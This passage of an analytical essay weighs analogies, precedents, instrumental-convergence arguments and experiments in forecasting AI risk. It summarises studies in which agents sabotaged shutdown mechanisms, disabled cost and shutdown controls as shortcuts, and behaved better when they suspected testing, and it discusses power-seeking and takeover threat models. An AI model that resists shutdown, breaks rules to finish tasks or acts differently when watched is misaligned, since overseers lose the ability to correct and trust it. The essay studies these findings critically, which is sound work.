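| 3 | 8 | 1.42 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.11 |

The factor in the last column falls after the third analogy because perfect agreement is a sign of bias. Even if the conclusion were true, ten unbiased analogies would all support it only about 11 per cent of the time.

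An analogy that points the other way can therefore make the whole set more convincing. If four analogies support the conclusion and a fifth doesn't, the supposed bias can't be at work, because it would have made all five point to the conclusion. The four multiply the odds by 16 and the fifth multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or one third, so together they multiply the odds by about 5.3. Five analogies that all agree multiply them by only 1.31. Real biases are seldom strong enough to affect every analogy, so one exception would make bias less likely but usually wouldn't rule it out.

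### Five comparisons with AI

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 metaphors for AI, including brains, aliens, slaves, weapons and electricity. If each had a 0.4 chance of supporting some false conclusion, we would expect about 22 of them to support it. So when someone has found five analogies for a claim, we learn almost nothing about whether it is true unless we know how they looked for them.

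Take the conclusion that advanced AI will change society faster than people can adapt. Five common comparisons seem to support it:

| Comparison | Why it suggests abrupt change | Its main flaw | Flaws it shares with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons within 100,000 years | AI training has no genome bottleneck | Chosen because it was dramatic; same event as the brain |
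| Human brain | It is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and can do far more | Brains don't learn by gradient descent | Chosen because it was dramatic; same event as natural selection |
| Industrial Revolution | Machines replaced muscle power and transformed the economy | Machines took decades to build and install, while people can copy software | Chosen because it was dramatic |
| Nuclear fission | Less than seven years separated its discovery from the first bombs | Physicists could calculate a chain reaction, and nobody has such a law for AI progress | Chosen because it was dramatic |
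| Contact between unequal societies | The Aztec empire fell about two years after the Spanish landed | The invaders came from outside and brought smallpox | Chosen because it was dramatic |

Each analogy has a different main flaw, and the flaws don't all bias the conclusion in the same direction. Most suggest that the analogy exaggerates how abrupt the change will be, but the slow spread of machines suggests that the Industrial Revolution understates it. This counts in favour of the set by the standard Lawlor and colleagues use.

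The shared flaws are more serious. The comparisons with natural selection and the brain both rely on the rise of human beings, so using both counts one event twice, as Botting warned. That leaves four analogies. People also remember all of these events because they changed the world dramatically, so a collection of them will suggest that AI will cause an upheaval whether or not it will.

The best way to correct this is to choose sources by a rule that ignores how they turned out. Someone interested in contact between societies could look at every well-recorded invasion by a technologically stronger society, including those of the Mapuche, who kept the Spanish out of much of southern Chile for centuries, and Ethiopia, which defeated an Italian army in 1896. Someone interested in technologies that affect the whole economy could add electricity, which took from about 1880 to 1950 to spread across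 the United States.

### What one new disanalogy does to the set

Suppose for now that the four remaining analogies are independent, that each doubles the odds, and that the conclusion starts at 20 per cent. A critic then finds a new difference:

| Effect of the new difference | Combined factor | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 80% |
| Removes all the support from one analogy | 8 | 67% |
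| Weakens every analogy from a factor of 2 to 1.5 | 5.1 | 56% |
| Removes all the support from every analogy | 1 | 20% |

A moderate difference that affects every analogy does more damage here than one that defeats a single analogy. If historians showed that smallpox alone had brought down the Aztecs, the other three comparisons would be unaffected. An enforceable agreement that let governments halt AI development at the first sign of trouble would weaken all four, because the people who stood to lose from the change couldn't stop it in any of the historical cases.

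The result is different if there is a 50 per cent chance that all the analogies point to the conclusion only because people chose dramatic sources. The probability of the conclusion is then about 26 per cent whether there are four analogies or three. A critic who refutes them one at a time will achieve very little until the last one, and would do better to ask how the arguer chose them.

### Chains and clusters

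Some arguments use several analogies to support different premises. For example, someone may cite evolution to show that AI systems will have unwanted goals, the nuclear arms race to show that governments won't slow down, and the Spanish conquest to show that a stronger party can take over quickly. These analogies don't back each other up, because the conclusion depends on all three premises. If each premise has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 51 per cent. A disanalogy that lowers one of them to 0.2 lowers the total to 13 per cent.

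Holden Karnofsky's essay *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2014, contrasts two ways of reasoning. A sequence thinker uses one model of the world and accepts whatever follows from the best guess at each step. A cluster thinker considers a question from several perspectives and weighs their conclusions against each other. Karnofsky's example of sequence thinking is Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), which has ten steps that Hanson rates at 50 to 80 per cent each. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is about 11 per cent. If the correct figure for one step is 1 in 100,000 and the other nine stay at 80 per cent, the chance falls to about 1 in 750,000.

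Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for decisions, partly because one mistake does less harm. He also limits how much an uncertain perspective can count, however extreme its claim. He gives no more weight to a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another than to a shaky argument that it is 10 times as important. He thinks sequence thinking is better for discovering unusual ideas and for explaining them to other people, because they can challenge each step.

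Besides looking for errors, a critic of AI analogies can follow Karnofsky's recommendation to ask how uncertain an argument is, and whether arguments based on substantially different models of the world reach the same conclusion. But limiting each perspective's weight doesn't protect against a bias that all the perspectives share. Karnofsky also treats conventional wisdom as one of the perspectives, so a strange conclusion needs stronger support than a familiar one. This can make people slow to accept strange conclusions that are true. He admits that he at first resisted several ideas he now considers extremely important, including some about global catastrophic risks.

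### Whether analogies rank below models and reference classes

In the online debate that followed Matthew Barnett's criticism of AI analogies, one participant proposed that people should be free to use analogies but should treat them as weak evidence, ranked below models and reference classes. A model is an explicit account of how causes produce a result. A reference class is a set of past cases that we can count, such as all the drugs that have entered clinical trials. The participant thought it fair to answer an analogy with a counteranalogy, as long as both sides soon move on to discussing how closely each one fits.

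The ranking is a sensible default. A good reference class includes the dull cases as well as the dramatic ones, which removes the main bias in the five comparisons above. A good model can predict what will happen when conditions change. But models and reference classes aren't always good. Levins's misleading result came from two mathematical models, and a long chain of guesses about AI is a model too. People also have to decide which past cases are similar enough to belong in a reference class, and they can disagree about that as much as about analogies. The participant accepted this and said that a reference class is good to the extent that its choice is uncontroversial.

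An analogy can be useful even when anyone can find one for the other side, because its connection may survive criticism when its rival's doesn't. People sometimes conclude from such exchanges that analogies are worthless, but the exchanges show only that the existence of an analogy is weak evidence. If people could always find an analogy for any claim, finding one would be no evidence for it, since they would have found one even if the claim were false.

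Comparing rival analogies can also reveal which fact a dispute depends on. In lawsuits over AI image generators, artists have argued that the programs are essentially sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their training pictures. According to the Institute for Law & AI, some people reply that the programs are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Neither analogy shows how the programs work, but together they raise the question of whether the trained model contains copies of the pictures, which engineers can investigate. Once engineers have answered that question, a court has much less need for either analogy.

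Analogies rank below models and reference classes as evidence, but that is no reason to ignore them when neither is available. For example, archaeologists found odd marks on the necks of clay pots made by the Moche, an ancient people of Peru. Potters in Peru today use similar marks to tell their pots apart when they share a kiln, so the archaeologists inferred that the Moche marks also showed ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analogy may be the only way to reach such conclusions about the past, although some archaeologists dispute this.

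## Answering the objection that AI has no precedent

A disanalogy such as the genome bottleneck weakens only the arguments that depend on the two cases being alike in that respect. The radical novelty objection is much broader. According to it, advanced AI is so unlike anything before it that no precedent is relevant. A critic who could show this could reject every analogy between AI and earlier cases without examining it.

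People make this objection in three strengths:

- **Weak:** precedents are poor guides to advanced AI.
- **Limited:** no precedent bears on some particular question about advanced AI.
- **Strong:** no precedent bears on any question about advanced AI.

The weak form is often a fair warning, but it justifies only lower confidence. The journalist Derek Thompson made a limited claim of this kind in 2026, when he wrote that AI able to improve itself would have "no precedent in history". He added that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. Even if he is right, we could still learn from history how companies are likely to use such a system.

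If the strong form of the objection were right, we also could not infer from experience that a superintelligence's data centre will need electricity, or that its developer will want to make money. Hardly anyone believes the strong form when it is spelled out, but people sometimes argue as if they did when they dislike a precedent.

### The objection on both sides

People who worry about AI use the objection to discount reassuring track records. *The technology bucket error* argues that the benefits of past inventions don't show that AI will turn out well, because technologies are too varied for "all tech" to be a valid reference class. People have replied to its author that everyone thinks this time is different.

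Sceptics use this objection against alarming estimates of AI risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can justify a figure for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but they call extinction by AI "an event like no other". Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as precedents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

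People who raise this objection say that forecasters can only guess without a reference class or a reliable theory. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3 per cent. Among people with training and a good record in forecasting, the median was 0.38 per cent. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money as an incentive, and few changed their minds.

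We can't use track records to decide whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculate that, on a mixture of likely and unlikely events, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare risks for a whole career without anyone being able to tell.

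Narayanan and Kapoor make the limited form of the objection. They call the uniqueness of AI risk a matter of degree and accept that past breakthroughs and disasters are informative. They deny only that precedents can produce an estimate of the risk good enough to show the public that costly restrictions are justified.

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated the probability of extinction by AGI before 2070 by choosing and combining past cases in different ways, and got results from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The highest figure is more than 1,600 times the lowest, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. But the range still rules out some answers. Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk deserves concern even without speculation, and that most of the reference classes don't make doom more likely than not.

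Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay, and that defence would need support other than the lack of a reference class.

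They add that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. This may be a good rule for governments, but it doesn't affect how likely extinction is.

### Cowen's uncertainty and Alexander's starship

The economist Tyler Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He argued that nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do, so every specific scenario is unlikely. He called existential risk a distant possibility, like every other future we might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

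Scott Alexander replied to this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could say what would happen next, but that shouldn't comfort us. Listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving each a 1 per cent chance wouldn't help either, because the list could be any length and its items needn't be equally likely.

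Alexander also showed how easily people can find base rates that point to opposite conclusions. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0 per cent. But a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human ancestor about a dozen times, and he says the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. Members of the LessWrong forum call arguing this way "reference class tennis".

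Both records are weaker evidence than they look. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so anyone counting will always find zero. The succession of human species was also messier than Alexander describes. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived at the same time in East Africa for hundreds of thousands of years, and many people alive today have some Neanderthal ancestry.

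Alexander says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. That can't be right for every statement. If we know nothing about whether the aliens will kill us all, rule us or leave us alone, his rule gives these three outcomes probabilities that add up to 150 per cent. His better point is that anyone who offers an estimate, even one as vague as "distant", should give an argument for it. His own estimate for extinction by AI was 33 per cent.

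He is a little unfair to Cowen, who expected a great deal of harm along with the good. Cowen had other reasons for going ahead: the long period of stability was ending anyway, AI could help with other dangers, and waiting might let China take the lead. People can dispute each reason, but none follows from ignorance about the future.

Cowen also thought AI had precedents. He inferred from printing and fossil fuels that AI's effects are unpredictable, and he cited fire as a danger that was worth accepting. Anyone who accepts these comparisons has to ask what the earlier cases have in common with AI. Using fire was worth the danger partly because people survived most fires and learned from them, which they couldn't do if AI caused their extinction.

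### Differences supplied on demand

A 2026 post, *But AI is Different*, accuses people who worry about AI of relying on a premise that nothing can refute. Whenever someone offers a reassuring precedent, they reply that a superintelligence would be different. The post gives three examples, and the last column here adds what each reply would need:

| Reassuring argument | Reply | What the reply needs |
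|---|---|---|
| People have controlled coerced populations for millennia, so we can control AI | Those people had human goals and limited power | Evidence that AI systems will be more powerful than their overseers |
| Humans and chimpanzees aren't strict optimisers, so AI needn't be | Enough intelligence finds things to optimise and ways round obstacles | A reason why greater intelligence would make a system optimise more strictly |
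| A shortage of computing power will stop AI from rapidly improving itself | A more capable system will get round the shortage | A plausible way round it |

According to the post, superintelligence fits no reference class because it lies outside any sample, and enough intelligence can supposedly remove any obstacle. Since nobody has specified the system, it can also differ from a precedent in whatever way the argument requires. The post says this premise, rather than any fact, explains why some well-informed people put the risk at 1 per cent and others at 50.

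*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some evidence that optimists and pessimists about existential risk from AI agree on the facts. The study used language models to extract the reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, and found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones on existential risk. The two sides rarely disagreed about the present state of the world, and differed mainly about causes and forecasts. But evidence can still bear on a disagreement about causes, so the study doesn't show that either side's premises are impossible to refute.

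The post's complaint about the computing power reply is fair, because "it will find a way" could be said of any obstacle. A better reply would state the conditions it depends on. For example, Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much each improvement in AI must speed up research for progress to sustain itself, and later measurements can show whether improvements speed it up that much.

The reply about control is better. Masters controlled coerced populations partly because they had more weapons and were better organised. Overseers would lack these advantages over a system more powerful than they are, so that part of the connection would not hold. Masters also kept control less reliably than the argument implies. In 1250 the Mamluks, soldiers whom Egypt's rulers had bought as slaves, killed the sultan and took over the country. Someone who doubts that we can control AI could cite them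 instead of claiming that AI is different.

*But AI is Different* also argues that scholars with full archives still can't agree on what ended slavery or how much the internet added to economic output, so armchair reasoning about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. A comment under the post, from an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent called Luci, points out that this also counts against confident comparisons between AI and earlier technologies, because when it is hard to say what caused past events, it is also hard to tell whether the same causes are present in AI.

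Another commenter thought the value of history depends on the question. In their view, the records of other technologies are a pretty good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it will automate all human intellectual work, because AI has a clear way of doing that and electricity and television never did. The commenter saw no good alternative to conceptual reasoning for judging whether humans will lose power to AI.

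The distinction between adoption and control holds up well when we look at the causes in each case. Firms take years to adopt a new technology because they have to retrain staff, replace old equipment and satisfy regulators, and most of that applies to AI too. Past technologies stayed under human control because they had no plans of their own, which may not be true of advanced AI. But the commenter is too quick to dismiss history as a guide to control. There are many records of people losing control to other people, such as the Egyptian rulers overthrown by their Mamluk slave soldiers, and some of the causes may also apply to AI even though no machine has ever seized power.

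### What has to be new

As Goodman and Watanabe showed, any two things differ in countless ways, so every event is new under some description. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. This looked unique because no country had ever left, but it could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, all of which had happened before.

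To defeat an argument from precedent, an objector has to show that the connection between the known cases and the predicted event is new, not just that the event would be. No civilisation has recorded an asteroid impact that ruined harvests across the world, but scientists can still estimate the risk because thousands of small impacts show how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky. Narayanan and Kapoor accept these estimates but warn that the method works only because an impact is a purely physical process. Nobody knows of a similar law linking the small failures of present AI systems to the chance of a global catastrophe.

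Two speakers in the study by Koçak and colleagues disagree about whether past technologies are a good guide to AI. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, argues that throughout history people have developed countermeasures to each technological breakthrough. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that existential risks, unlike failures of cybersecurity, allow no second chance. LeCun's analogy depends on a second chance, because countermeasures usually come from people who survived an early attack and learned from it. Yampolskiy's difference is therefore critical if early AI failures would be fatal. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, which would keep early failures small enough to learn from. Calling AI unprecedented wouldn't help either of them, because their disagreement depends on whether people could recover from the first failures.

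Some uses of precedent don't require much similarity. Hatz found that scholars also use nuclear history to supply concepts and to make ambitious proposals thinkable. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction. In their version, a state that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would expect its rivals to attack its AI infrastructure, and the threat might deter it. Whether this would work depends partly on how vulnerable data centres are. Someone who rejects every comparison between AI and nuclear weapons can still judge the proposal on such facts.

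### Applying the objection evenly

Anyone who says that AI has no precedent also has to give up the precedents that support their own view. The claim would rule out pessimists' appeals to natural selection and the Spanish conquest, as well as optimists' appeals to aviation safety and the record of past inventions. Yampolskiy would have to drop one of his own premises, that nobody has ever kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely.

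Some invented numbers show what happens when people apply the objection to one side only. Suppose that, apart from any precedents, you put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 4. An alarming precedent doubles the odds and a comforting one halves them:

| Precedents you accept | Odds of catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Only the alarming one | 1 to 2 | 33% |
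| Only the comforting one | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Neither | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Rejecting only the comforting precedent gives a probability of 33 per cent, and rejecting only the alarming one gives 11 per cent. Rejecting both returns the estimate to the background probability of 20 per cent. A comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* makes the same point without numbers, arguing that if we really were radically uncertain about how safe AI is, optimists should become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

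The objection doesn't supply a background probability, and its strong form would leave very little evidence for estimating one. Present AI systems are themselves precedents for advanced ones. If no precedent bears on advanced AI, then experiments in which today's models deceive people are irrelevant, and so are the millions of conversations in which they behave well. Few people on either side would accept that, and anyone who did would have to rely entirely on methods that need no precedent. People who treat present models as evidence have to ask which features of those models will carry over, as they would with any other source.

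The objection also doesn't settle what anyone should do. Luci argues in a comment that wide uncertainty is a reason for caution when the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. Whether this argument applies depends on what the gains and losses are, and on whether caution has dangers of its own, as Cowen thought.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* takes almost the opposite position to the radical novelty objection. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restate their view that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. It takes time for developers to turn a model into a useful product, for users to learn it, and for organisations and laws to change. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even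 though the drawbacks of not modernising it are now obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to arrive gradually even if its capabilities advance quickly.

This is compatible with what they wrote in 2024. Past technologies can show how slowly organisations change, even if they don't give us a probability of extinction. But the slow spread of electricity is no evidence that people will keep control of AI, and the *Guide* acknowledges that its economic and safety arguments are largely separate. Its safety argument is that developers can control AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. A reader could accept the precedents for slow adoption and still reject the safety argument.

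They again treated AI as one case in a series when they turned to government policy. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) quotes their view that better policymaking would help with AI and with all future interventions on technological harm.

Some critics of *AI as Normal Technology* accept that precedents apply but think it uses the wrong ones. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that it focuses on the most cautious users of AI, such as courts and hospitals, when the boldest users will set the pace. After Grok called itself "MechaHitler", its developer took it offline only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Which users matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. Hospitals can't gain productivity from AI until they adopt it, so cautious users will delay much of the economic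 benefit, but a single reckless user might be enough to cause a disaster.

Others object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that a change can arrive slowly and still be different in kind from earlier ones. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* adds that "normal" is the wrong word if the view allows for AI that could eventually replace people in much of what they do. A slow change can indeed be very unusual, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the *Guide* that they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal. Calling AI "different in kind" or "unprecedented" also doesn't identify which connection in the analogy the difference breaks.

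In Kapoor et al. (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, the two camps later agreed that AI behaves mostly like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, if it ever does. They still disagree about what happens afterwards. Adoption has always been slow partly because people had to learn new tools and redesign their work around them, but a strong AGI might do much of that itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so improving the systems can't remove them. For example, an AI that could redesign a hospital's procedures overnight would still need the hospital's permission to introduce them.

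## Reasoning about advanced AI without precedents

Someone who accepts the strong form of the radical novelty objection has to give up every comparison between advanced AI and natural selection, nuclear weapons or human workers. Most of the alternatives also need a comparison somewhere. The alternatives are to work out what any system with goals would have reason to do, run experiments on existing models, extend trends, calculate a probability for an event that has never happened, or look for a choice that makes sense whatever the probability is.

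### Goals and means

A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. It would have the same reason if it were sent to fetch tea instead.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, sets out the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest final goal could use a lot of resources. For example, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as checking doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about.

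This argument doesn't require AI to resemble anything. Bostrom combines it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so he doesn't assume that AI will want what people want. He uses human cases mainly to illustrate exceptions. For example, someone who doesn't especially like children may deliberately change a final goal by deciding to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

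Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people treat three claims of very different strength as one:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's future depends on the last claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and which doesn't follow from the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that pursuing a useful thing means giving up other things. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is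 unlikely to try to become one, since he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take.

These cases show that the inference is invalid, since one counterexample is enough to do that. But Thorstad's other goals keep him from robbing the bank, and we don't know whether an advanced AI system would have goals that restrain it.

### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to replace the informal argument with a proof. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal agent collects as much reward as it can. Turner and colleagues ask what such agents would do under many different reward functions.

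To illustrate the method with a toy case, an agent can either shut down forever or enter one of two rooms and stay there. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three states. An agent that cares about the long run chooses the state with the reward of 3. That state is shutdown in two of the six arrangements, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other four. With 999 rooms and 1,000 different rewards, shutting down would be best in only one arrangement in 1,000.

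Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the reward an agent could expect to collect starting from that state, averaged over reward functions. If we draw the rewards at random between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, while a position that lets the agent settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries and for any reward function, keeping more options open is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards among states as keeping fewer open.

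Turner and colleagues also state the limits of their result. It concerns optimal behaviour in finite environments, although later theorems relax this. It counts rearrangements of a reward function without estimating how likely developers are to produce each one, and Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking in their sense disempowers anyone.

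Thorstad makes that gap one of his main objections. By this definition, an agent that wants to save the whales gains power when it puts itself in a better position to save them. He also objects to the counting, because designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If we add 998 such states to the toy case with two rooms, entering Dreamland is best in 99.8 per cent of arrangements. So if the count predicts what AI systems will do, designers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland. If a clever agent would see all 998 states as one dull state, the count doesn't predict its behaviour, and we have no better reason to trust the original count.

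Goodman and Watanabe found the same problem with counting properties, because the total depends on how someone has already divided up the world. A defender of the theorems can answer that the world outside shutdown contains things an agent might care about, whereas imaginary sheep are all much alike. That answer is reasonable, but it relies on assumptions about what agents care about, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need very few such assumptions.

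Thorstad also denies that an agent could easily have had the rearranged values. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He concludes that a superintelligence wouldn't need perfect moral learning or perfect training data to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

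Thorstad's point about counting is sound, but that conclusion goes further and depends on a comparison with his own upbringing. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This shows that GPT-4o can tell what is wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence about the motives of a superintelligence. GPT-4o learned from human text what a decent answer looks like, and a superintelligence may differ from it. Thorstad therefore relies partly on two precedents, his upbringing and GPT-4o, to criticise an argument that avoids precedents.

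Gallow examines how much of the thesis holds if we know nothing about an agent's goals. He gives an imaginary superintelligence random desires and asks whether it is more likely than chance to choose a given option. He finds that it is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but has no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. For example, if its only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible, improving itself first would delay the milk.

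*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) also models ignorance of an agent's goals by treating them as random, but is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney proves that power is, in one sense, useful for most goals, but concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, one option might bring more money and another more allies. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because that much power would let it achieve almost anything.

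These arguments support the conclusion that a system will often have some reason to avoid shutdown if it has goals that extend into the future and chooses plans by their results. The arguments can't establish how strong that reason will be compared with the system's other goals, because that depends on training. Assuming random goals doesn't solve this problem, since developers don't choose goals at random.

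### Experiments on present models

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to show that shutting AI down will be catastrophically difficult, and that the argument from experiments needs much more evidence. In early experiments, models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working on simple maths problems, but a follow-up suggested that ambiguous instructions explained much of the sabotage.

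Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed a test to avoid such problems in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave AI agents seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a training run is about to end because of a cost limit. The agent can save its results and request an extension, or it can disable the cost and shutdown controls. Each task had eight versions, varying factors such as whether anyone was watching, how much was at stake and whether the official procedure could succeed. Ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

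The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent, but two of the eight versions permitted it, so this rate doesn't measure only disobedience. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

This is good evidence that some current models will break a rule when they can't finish a task otherwise, but it doesn't show that they value power or survival. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that they measured the models' actions, not the causes.

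To draw a conclusion about advanced AI, we have to treat the ten models as the source of an analogy and future systems as the target. The connection might be that training rewards finished tasks, so agents learn to finish them even when that means breaking the rules. Future developers will probably keep rewarding finished tasks, so the inference is reasonable. But greater ability could change the result in either direction, because a more capable agent will more often find an honest way to finish and will also find more shortcuts. We can't tell from the experiment which effect will be larger.

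Another possible disanalogy between tests and ordinary use is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to apply written rules against acting covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned being tested more often in its reasoning, and models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to situations that don't look like tests. The gap between behaviour in tests and in ordinary use could grow as models get better at recognising tests, so good results from a more capable model may be weaker evidence than the same results from a less capable one.

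### Trends

Extending a trend also involves a comparison, between the next few years and the last few. It needs the process that produced the trend to continue, and the measurements alone often can't show whether it will. Here one invented quantity doubles every year, and another grows almost identically at first but levels off near 1,000:

| Year | Doubles every year | Levels off near 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
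| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

Ordinary measurement error would make the two growth curves indistinguishable in year 4, but by year 15 one is more than 30 times the other. To choose between them, we need to know what drives the growth and what might limit it. For example, a training budget that starts at $1 billion and triples every year would reach $59 trillion after ten years, roughly half of current annual world output, so it will stop tripling before then, however regular its past growth looks. Extrapolation could also underestimate progress, which could speed up if AI improves AI research as much as Cunningham and colleagues think it might.

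A trend can also reverse. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 saved versions of one small language model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from successive points in its post-training. Each version answered the same 76 prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers showed reasoning such as planning to evade shutdown or hide bad behaviour. The rate of such reasoning was 25 per cent after the model had learned from example answers and 38 per cent after training on preferences between answers. It reached 46 per cent 200 steps into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, but was down to 12 per cent by the end of training. Someone who had stopped measuring at step 200 would have seen a rising trend and could have explained it by instrumental convergence.

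The exact figures are uncertain because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at the peak, though on 88 per cent at the end. The test also covers only one small model and measures its written answers rather than what it would do. Even so, it shows that a few points from the middle of a process can mislead people about how it ends.

Trends are most useful for predicting the measured quantity over a short period. METR's time horizons are a fair guide to the length of software tasks that AI systems will be able to complete next year, but they don't show what the systems will do with that ability.

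### Probabilities for events that have never happened

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace provided a rule that seems to need no precedent at all. We start by treating every possible yearly chance of success, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. Each year without success makes the higher values less plausible. After n such years, the average of what remains, and so the chance of success next year, is

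1 ÷ (n + 2).

Researchers have been trying to build a machine with general intelligence since about 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. If nobody has succeeded in 70 years, the rule gives 1/72, or 1.4 per cent, for next year. But someone might say that earlier researchers had no real chance, because their computers were far too slow, and count only the last ten years:

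| Years without success | Chance next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.4% | 12% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 48% |

(The last column uses m ÷ (n + m + 1), the chance of at least one success in the next m years.)

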